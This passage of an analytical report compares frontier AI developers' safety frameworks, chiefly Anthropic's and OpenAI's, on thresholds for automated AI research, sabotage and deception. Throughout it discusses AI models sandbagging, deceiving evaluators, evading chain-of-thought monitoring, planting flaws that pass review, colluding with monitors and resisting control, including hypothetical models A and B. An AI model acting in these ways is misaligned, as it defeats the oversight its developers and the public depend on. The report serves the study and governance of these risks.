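The sabotage threshold requires only moderate subterfuge. Anthropic warns that by the time developers reach the research threshold, AI systems might have "strong capabilities for deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence" and might be doing much of the research behind the developers' own risk assessments. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including carefully checking whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

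This is a warning about what may accompany research ability. It is not a further condition for crossing the threshold, so a model that is very bad at deception could still meet either test. But Anthropic does not assume that models will remain easy to catch as they become excellent researchers.

Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The logs would make unnoticed sabotage harder, provided that the AI reading them is trustworthy. If it shares a hidden flaw with the systems it watches, it may overlook the behaviour it is meant to catch. Anthropic also plans to test its methods for auditing models, partly by studying the models' internal workings and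 having testers try to defeat the audits.

### How AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 became the present thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic had no separate sabotage threshold and relied on its AI research thresholds to address sabotage risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two such thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, which the company created in March 2025 by splitting a single threshold from October 2024.

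A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights against most attackers, though not against states that specifically targeted the company. It also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic required this because, according to the change log, the danger at this level came mostly from "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems.

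Research ability was thus a proxy, though a weak one, for the ability to do damage from inside a company. A company might give a model access to all its systems long before the model could replace a junior researcher, and a model that could replace one might work in a sealed environment with nothing to sabotage.

AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic quantified as two years of progress in one. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2x a year, better algorithms contributed a further 2.8x, and improvements made after the main training run contributed 3x, for a combined yearly rate of about 35x. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x. The 3x was an informal estimate. If it were 2x instead, the yearly rate would be about 24x and the threshold roughly 550x.

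Version 2.2 applied this number to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. The precise test did not require showing that AI had caused the acceleration, although the general definition referred to an ability to cause it.

At first, Anthropic could rule out both levels if a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. For models past that checkpoint, it had to judge the thresholds directly. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

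In addition to those assessments, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it launched the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report contained much of what an affirmative case would have included, but Anthropic did not declare that the model had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both levels. It gave sabotage its own threshold, called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". Anthropic has since changed the name but not the definition. For research, the test became whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

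Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and introduced the two current routes. Anthropic called this a clarification, though its change log mentions "some substantive changes". One replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This new baseline is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it directly, whereas anyone could try to measure progress between 2018 and 2024.

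The February rewrite also changed the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Under the present policy, the research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so a model no longer counts as having crossed it when Anthropic is in doubt.

This matters a lot for the uncertain verdicts on the July models and Mythos 5.2. Under the old burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to show that these models were unlikely to have crossed the threshold, and it isn't clear that it could have.

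### What the looser commitments change

Crossing a research threshold also used to bring stricter security requirements. At AI R&D-5, version 2.2 required at least enough security to protect model weights from theft by states. The present policy has a similar standard, but only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. For its own part, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. These projects might eventually produce better protection than the old standard required, but Anthropic can complete them without meeting that standard.

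Some of the work planned for the threshold began or finished before Anthropic declared it met. The company had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October Anthropic completed a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, while the plan in the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general. Early preparation is welcome, but it means the declaration changed less than the length of the list suggests.

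Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. A footnote in version 2.2 of the older policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

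This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause. It does not explain the change in the burden of proof, because a company can presume that it has crossed a threshold without promising to stop. The company also argues that lighter consequences make it easier to admit to a crossing. Its conduct in November gives this some support, since Anthropic declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had reached it. But that is a single case, and the declaration came in a document meant to warn investors about risks. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reported that trading in the company's shares was due to begin on 19 November.

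Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

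Both promises depend on the research threshold, since a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses that threshold. The definition is awkward to apply to the doubling route, which concerns the pace of progress rather than any one model. Even after the November declaration, whether the first promise could apply depends on whether a model that crosses the threshold is imminent. If such a model is imminent, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, must approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

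## OpenAI: a research threshold in one document and a combined autonomy and deception tier in another

Anthropic defines its sabotage and research thresholds in one policy, while OpenAI covers the same concerns in two documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now at version 2, is the company's own plan for severe risks and has thresholds for AI research but none for deception. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It contains three "loss of control" tiers, each combining a level of autonomous work with a level of skill at evading detection.

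When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

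The governance framework's top two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the older document's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The loss-of-control tiers have no counterpart in the older document, so readers can't look up what OpenAI would have to do at those tiers.

| Question | AI self-improvement (High and Critical) | Loss of control (Tiers 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
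| What does OpenAI judge? | A model or an agent | A model |
| Ability, tendency or outcome? | Usefulness to researchers at High, an ability or an outcome at Critical | Ability |
| Baseline | OpenAI's researchers and pace of progress in 2024 | Human experts for autonomy, monitoring and tests for evasion |
| Burden of proof | OpenAI's overall judgement | OpenAI's overall judgement, in which doubt has sometimes counted as a crossing |
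| Evidence | Tests, expert studies and, for one indicator, the pace of progress | Tests and expert studies |
| What crossing requires | Security controls at High, a halt at Critical | Nothing specific to a tier |

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a broader approach that would bring together safeguards in training and deployment, but gave no date. Constantin reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team that owned the framework.

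OpenAI does not seem to have released the new version of its Preparedness Framework yet. On 28 September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none is a new Preparedness Framework. Version 2 therefore remains the best guide to OpenAI's thresholds, although the company's practices have gone beyond it.

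Some newer practices don't depend on thresholds. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model of "Sol capability or higher", meaning at least as capable as its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. After a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

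This safeguard against deception starts once a model reaches a general level of ability and doesn't require a test of how well the model deceives. The advantage is that a model can't escape the monitoring by hiding its skill at deception. But which models the safeguard covers depends on what OpenAI means by "Sol capability", and OpenAI gives no measure of that.

### What counts as High or Critical self-improvement

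OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the High threshold when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline.

The High threshold measures added labour rather than faster progress. A model at High would be worth 200 extra engineers to a laboratory with 200 researchers. High is easier to reach than Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 threshold, which required a model to automate a junior researcher's whole job.

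OpenAI treats High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that the Critical level would require. The only requirement it lists at High is security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model.

A model reaches Critical when it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough:

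- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It must do so "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Neither indicator amounts to full automation. Researchers who still choose every project might produce a new generation in four weeks with enough help from AI, while a superhuman agent might speed up research very little if it had to wait for computing power. Because OpenAI defines Critical by these indicators, a model could presumably reach it in either case.

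At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic attaches an automatic halt to its research threshold. But OpenAI itself judges both the standard and whether it has met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities.

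The only example so far comes from cybersecurity, where the halt has the same wording. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It paused a significant number of Astra workloads but allowed others to continue if they met new security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so.

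"Halt" therefore meant a partial pause of a few weeks. Such a pause would be harder to arrange for self-improvement, because the dangerous activity would be ordinary AI research.

OpenAI starts with automated tests with preset warning scores and orders deeper studies if they seem necessary. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

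### The LessWrong critique and its arithmetic

In May 2026 another LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objected that the Critical threshold takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

The post interprets "several months" as six. It assumes that progress jumps immediately to five times its normal pace and stays there, and concludes that roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator applied. But 5 × 6 months is 30 months, or two and a half years. Half a year of that would have happened anyway, so the extra progress is two years. If "several" means three months, the total is 15 months.

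A sudden jump is unlikely, however. If the pace rose steadily from 1x to 5x over the preceding six months, it would average 3x and add another 18 months of progress, bringing the total to four years. "Roughly three years" is a fair estimate, though the post's assumptions don't quite produce it.

OpenAI could act sooner than this, because Version 2 also requires additional safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. The post does not discuss this rule. It dismisses the leading indicator on the grounds that a superhuman researcher would already exist by the time it applied. The forecast rule partly answers that complaint, but it works only if OpenAI makes the forecast, and the framework does not explain how OpenAI would do so.

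The post contrasts OpenAI's factor of 5 with Anthropic's factor of 2. A lower factor would take effect earlier, but the two companies use different baselines, and Anthropic's threshold doesn't require it to stop. A company can reasonably set a higher threshold for halting its work than for publishing more reports.

The complaint about measurement is harder to answer because OpenAI does not define a generation, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or specify how long "several months" is. If OpenAI released smaller updates more often, new models might appear every four weeks even if research had not sped up.

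The LessWrong post goes further and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be within the margin of error. As evidence, it cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly algorithms for pre-training, the first main stage of training, become more efficient. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a 3.2-fold range.

If the pace in 2024 and the later, faster pace were both that uncertain, with independent errors, a measured speed-up of 5x could be anything from about 2.2x to 11x. That range is too wide to confirm a factor of 5, but it does rule out no acceleration. A measured speed-up of 2x could be anything from about 0.9x to 4.5x, so Anthropic's lower threshold would be even harder to verify with such data. The true uncertainty may be larger because, according to the post, recent gains come mostly from later stages of training, which researchers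 measure less precisely.

The post cites the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence on outside evaluation. Outside organisations, including American and British government institutes, tested the model's biological or cyber capabilities, and another outside evaluator, Apollo, examined sandbagging. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. The framework permits this because OpenAI promises independent evaluation only when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available.

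The post also criticises a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI again judges for itself whether it has met them.

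The post proposes instead that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body measure it. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Two months is the post's guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The post assumes that the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months and expresses hope that its proposed limit leaves roughly two years to prepare. Two years would allow nearly seven doublings, or growth of about 116 times, which implies a starting horizon of less than three hours, given 160 working hours in a month. If models were already past that point in May 2026, they would reach the limit sooner. The proposal would still be much easier to check than OpenAI's wording.

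No reply from OpenAI appears beneath the post. One commenter argued for stopping immediately because each new model shortens the path to superintelligence. The response was that an immediate pause would be ideal, but a future limit is more politically acceptable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed shared industry-wide capability limits, but it does not fix the definitions that the post criticised.

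### Sandbagging and undermining safeguards have no levels

Version 2 sets High and Critical levels for self-improvement but not for deception. OpenAI lists sandbagging and "undermining safeguards" as Research Categories, which it studies but has not given these levels. Undermining safeguards includes deception, colluding with monitoring models, and planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code. OpenAI defines both categories as an "ability and propensity", so they cover a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

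Only Tracked Categories have levels, and each must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not explain which criteria each kind of deception fails, but it gives two general reasons for keeping a capability in a Research Category: nobody can yet measure it rigorously, or it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Both reasons plausibly apply to deception.

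Because deception has no levels, a model can't cross a threshold or trigger a halt just by becoming better at it. Deception matters only through its effect on other categories. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI may look for a test method that overcomes this, or use a cautious upper bound on the model's honest score. For example, a model might score 40% on a biology test with a warning mark of 60%. If testers find that it held back and could have scored between 50% and 65%, OpenAI would use 65% and treat the model as past the mark.

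For undermining safeguards, OpenAI's possible response is to require that its argument for the safeguards withstand the "discovered capability and/or propensity". The response applies only to models that are High or Critical in some tracked category. That limit excludes few of OpenAI's leading models in practice, because OpenAI had already assessed models before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. The word "discovered" is a bigger problem, since OpenAI would not discover an ability that a model hid well.

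Version 2 comes closest to a deception threshold in its cybersecurity category. At the High level, OpenAI warns that a model able to act autonomously for long periods and bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI lists no safeguards against misalignment for High self-improvement, although a model that does research inside the company would have many opportunities for sabotage. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on these safeguards for a model that reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. This requirement would close the gap, but OpenAI presents it only as a potential response.

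OpenAI can argue that such safeguards are sufficient by making one or more of five claims: that the model can't act autonomously, that its values are good, that it follows instructions, that oversight would catch it misbehaving, and that it lacks the access to cause harm. The claim about values depends partly on finding few signs of deception or scheming, but a model skilled at deception would also show few signs. The claim about oversight is stronger, because testers can train a deliberately hostile agent, or play the part of one, and check whether the monitors notice.

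### The three loss-of-control tiers

In the governance framework, OpenAI does give deception levels, but combines each with a level of autonomous work.

| Tier | Autonomous work | Evading detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but does not approach human experts | Shows basic situational awareness when testers elicit it, and deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
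| 2 | Has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, with some strengths and weaknesses | Can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 3 | Outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and works autonomously for extended periods | Has enough situational awareness and stealth that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

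OpenAI illustrates Tier 1 with a model that can subtly underperform when told to. A Tier 2 model can insert software flaws that survive expert review, and a Tier 3 model can acquire resources while people try to stop it. None of the tiers requires a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive.

The column on autonomous work covers complex tasks in general, so it is not an AI research threshold. A model that matched experts at long software projects would probably still be useful in AI research. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", but self-improvement does not appear in any of the three descriptions. The exception may refer to the levels in the Preparedness Framework.

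Tiers 2 and 3 are close in the evasion column, because if a model can reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring, that monitoring can't reliably detect what it does. Tier 2 may concern evading tests and Tier 3 evading control in real use, but OpenAI does not draw this distinction, so the tiers differ mostly in autonomy. Tier 3 also closely resembles Google DeepMind's second deceptive alignment level, at which monitoring is no longer enough. Google DeepMind dropped that level in April 2026.

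Reaching a tier does not trigger any particular safeguard. As a general rule, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it must document why it accepts the risk of each model it deploys. It may consult outside experts when a model approaches a new tier. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal use where models might circumvent oversight.

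### A model that meets half of Tier 2

A hypothetical model A meets only the autonomy half of Tier 2. It completes week-long software projects as well as an experienced engineer, but when testers ask it to hide a flaw in its code, reviewers find the flaw in 18 of 20 attempts, and its chain of thought usually reveals the plan. A hypothetical model B meets only the evasion half. It fails at any project longer than an hour, but reviewers miss 18 of the 20 flaws it hides, and its chain of thought never shows any sign of the deception.

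OpenAI does not explain how to classify such models, and the text allows at least three readings.

| Reading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 requires both halves, and other models stay in Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Either half is enough for Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| A model must fit the whole description of a tier | No tier | No tier |

The wording gives some support to requiring both halves, because OpenAI doesn't use the capitalised "OR" here that separates alternatives in its highest tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. But neither model fits Tier 1, which covers models that do not approach human experts and describes deception only in narrow scenarios. Model A is too capable for it, and model B deceives too well. If either half is enough, model A falls in a tier for reliable evasion although it is bad at hiding anything.

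OpenAI might avoid the problem by choosing the tier that fits best overall, since it describes its decisions as a "holistic judgment". It also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. That practice could put both models in Tier 2 even if the tier requires both halves. Testers might suspect that model A let reviewers catch it on purpose, and they would have even more reason to doubt model B's poor results on long projects because they had seen how well it deceives. But OpenAI gives the practice as an example of past caution and does not promise to follow it every time.

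No specific safeguard depends on the tier, so the ambiguity may make little difference to what OpenAI does. It matters more to anyone using the tiers to date a capability. Suppose OpenAI's models match human experts in March and learn to evade detection reliably in September. They reach Tier 2 in March if either ability is enough, and in September if both are necessary. The dates would be the same if the abilities arrived in the opposite order, so an outsider would need separate results for each ability to know which came first.

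## Other developers and the European Code of Practice

OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers are hard to apply, but they describe degrees of skill at evading detection, and few other developers publish anything comparable. Meta has thresholds for both deception and AI research, as does the joint framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Microsoft and Amazon each have a threshold for AI research only. xAI, which makes the Grok models, publishes no threshold for either.

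### What became of xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025, xAI published a *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that set a numerical condition for releasing a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure to lie contradicts the answers it gives without that pressure.

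xAI no longer publishes that limit. Its version of 31 December 2025 still promised "quantitative thresholds", but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains no MASK score and no other numerical limit. The company writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before it accepts a risk, without printing the tiers. They may exist in documents that outsiders don't see, in which case outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached one.

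xAI's current framework treats deception as a tendency. It measures "concerning model propensities that hypothetically might exacerbate loss of control risks", such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). xAI notes that many loss-of-control scenarios assume skills such as hacking, which it already tracks as a misuse risk. Tracking these skills covers a model that copies itself onto other servers, but not one that quietly skews the results of an experiment it was asked to run. xAI organised its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in the same way, with loss of control among the behaviours and separate tests of ability for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

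Even the old limit could not have served as a deception threshold, because how often a model lies is a poor guide to how well it lies. Suppose one model lies in 10% of trials and its lies are nearly impossible to detect, while another lies in 60% and is caught every time. A 50% limit would stop only the second model, even though the first is better at deceiving.

Training can also change how often a model deceives without changing how well it can deceive. A developer that rewards honest answers might reduce the rate from 60% to 20%, yet the model could still deceive well if a new instruction or further training led it to. A model that recognises that it is being tested can also behave well until the test ends.

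A model that exceeds a limit on tendency has failed, while a model that exceeds an ability threshold needs stronger safeguards, even if it has never misbehaved.

xAI ran into this problem almost at once. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, records that a week after publishing the framework the company announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The argument about capabilities may have been sound, but the framework had no ability threshold for loss of control against which to check it. The argument about use is weak, since a coding agent has more chances to plant a flaw than a chatbot does. In the newsletter version of the post, the same critic objected that MASK has almost nothing to do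 with catastrophic misalignment in the first place.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, now comes closest to xAI's old rule. As an "illustrative example" of its criteria for accepting risk, Meta gives a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. If the MASK score is the share of answers that aren't lies, as "at least" suggests, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still pass, which is looser than the limit xAI dropped. But Meta applies these figures only to models that have already shown certain abilities. This order is more sensible, because a model's abilities determine whether it needs closer study, and its tendencies then help to show how much risk it poses.

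### AI research thresholds with no counterpart for deception

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from the Paris AI summit of 2025 and has one threshold for AI research. It covers a model capable of "replacing human researchers and fully automating the research, development, and deployment" of advanced AI that poses severe risk. The threshold is demanding because the model must handle deployment as well as research. The reference to severe risk may also exclude a model that could automate research only on harmless models.

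Amazon treats research automation as a form of misuse. It describes all its thresholds as abilities that could cause significant harm "if misused", and its safeguards are meant to stop malicious users from eliciting those abilities. When tests demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold, Amazon won't release it publicly without such safeguards. But this rule would not apply to a model that Amazon kept internal and used to build its successors, which is the use in which automated research would matter most. Deception is not among the thresholds. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, which applies the framework to one of the company's own models, lists only weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

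Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), dated February, shares its title with OpenAI's later document but has a different structure. It grades "advanced autonomy" at four levels:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help when something complex goes wrong |
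| High | A range of tasks worth several days of human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" |

Only Microsoft's Critical level is an AI research threshold. Google DeepMind used nearly the same wording in 2024 but has since relaxed the cost condition. Under Microsoft's definition, a model could do almost all of an AI laboratory's coding and greatly speed up its research but still be rated High. Microsoft requires further review and mitigations at both levels, which makes this gap less important.

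Microsoft has to bring a model rated high or critical down to low or medium before deploying it. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment. For biological weapons, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Autonomy is harder to deal with because many customers would be paying for a model that can work for days without help. Microsoft refers in one place to lowering the model's risk and in another to lowering its capability rating. For autonomy, only lowering the risk seems realistic.

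The same update made loss of control a tracked capability, which Microsoft defines as an ability to "undermine effective human control through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". This could be the start of a deception threshold, but it has no levels, and Microsoft is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. The benchmarks in the company's early screening cover general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering rather than evasion, so a model that was good at hiding things but mediocre at everything else might never reach the deeper tests.

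### AI research and deception as failures of control

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April and included AI research under that heading. One outcome it wants to prevent is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, which could happen if AI development moved faster than the company's testing or if models behaved differently in tests than in real use. Meta therefore treats fast research and deception as two causes of the same failure. The other outcome is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, because the model disables its monitors or adapts its behaviour to evade them.

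Meta tests for these dangers in two stages. A model goes on to closer study if it does any one of the following:

- It consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more.
- It changes its performance on important benchmarks when testers try to elicit this.
- It carries out a side task that conflicts with its main task, and completes both almost as reliably as it completes the main task alone.

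Two hours is the bottom of the two-to-eight-hour range that Anthropic used for a similar checkpoint in 2025, so the first stage probably clears few leading models today.

In the second stage, a model meets the research test if it can do work typical of "a senior research engineer improving AI capabilities at Meta", "and/or" if it makes AI progress substantially faster than before. It meets the deception test if it can recognise an evaluation, adapt its performance to look compliant and avoid detection with "high consistency". Meta also counts a model as meeting the deception test if the company "cannot rule out the presence of such evasion capability with reasonable confidence". Meta has no such rule for research, and Google DeepMind's definitions have the same asymmetry.

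Meta explains how it would recognise a substantial acceleration, which Google DeepMind no longer does. A model would have to saturate new benchmarks (score so high that they stop being informative) within six months of their release. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and agentic tasks, for at least two of the latest benchmarks released in each field within an 18-month period.

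Outsiders could check much of this from published scores. But the test measures speed rather than acceleration. If models had always saturated new benchmarks within five months, they would meet the test without any change of pace. A run of easy benchmarks could also produce a false alarm, and very hard ones could hide a real acceleration. The test also does not establish that AI caused the change.

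Models that seem to contribute substantially to one of these dangers then undergo further analysis, including safety cases, to determine whether they are High or Critical. Meta may deploy a High model, even to its own staff, only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Amazon's narrower rule covers only public release. Meta may also continue developing a Critical model only if the risk is acceptable. The first version of the framework used the word "Stop" at this level, but Meta replaced it with "Develop with Mitigations".

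The Chinese framework also classes both subjects as loss-of-control risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies the framework to seven areas, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" and "strategic deception and scheming". Yellow lines give early warning, and red lines mark intolerable levels, at which a developer should suspend development or deployment.

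The AI research threshold in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is unusual because it includes the word "uncontrolled". The framework's project page describes the area as AI research and development "outside intended control", which, read literally, might exclude a model that doubled the pace of research under close supervision. The lab tests for scheming through sandbagging and dishonesty under pressure, so its evidence on deception covers both the tendency to deceive and the ability to do so.

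In the 2025 tests, some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception, but no model crossed the one for AI research. The two lines may not be equally far from serious harm, so these results do not show that deception will become dangerous first.

### What the Code of Practice leaves open

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. xAI's own framework uses the Code's definition of loss of control, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists deception, resistance to changes of goal, self-improvement, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the possible causes.

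Signatories must also consider a list of capabilities and propensities when they look for risks. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight, recognising an evaluation, planning over long periods and automating AI research. The propensities include misalignment with human intentions or values, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems.

The Code doesn't fix a level for any of these. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Every tier must also refer to capabilities, so a signatory could not rely on a dishonesty rate alone, as xAI once did. Requiring an unreached tier prevents a developer from running out of thresholds, but it doesn't set how high the next one should be, so a developer whose model had reached the top tier could add another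 just above it.

Under Measure 4.2, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories then decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they consider its risks acceptable. Microsoft cites the Code in its change log as one reason for its February update but has published no tier for loss of control. California's frontier AI law also leaves developers to define their own thresholds.

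### The documents compared

| Question | xAI | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Shanghai and Concordia | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception threshold? | None published | Yes | No | No | Yes | Left to signatories |
| AI research threshold? | None published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to signatories |
| What does the developer judge? | Models | Models | Models | Models | Models and agents | Models |
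| Ability, tendency or outcome? | Tendency, for deception | All three | Ability | Ability | Ability and tendency | Ability, with tendency optional |
| Baseline | Not stated | Senior engineer, speed of saturation, monitors in place | Human labour and its cost | Human researchers | Intended control | Left to signatories |
| Burden of proof | Overall judgement | Doubt counts for evasion only | Overall judgement | Tests must demonstrate a crossing | Test results against yellow and red lines | Left to signatories |
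| Evidence | Behavioural tests and monitoring | Two stages of tests, benchmark trends | Benchmarks, then deeper tests | Benchmarks, expert attacks, user studies | Benchmarks and expert attacks | Must be measurable |
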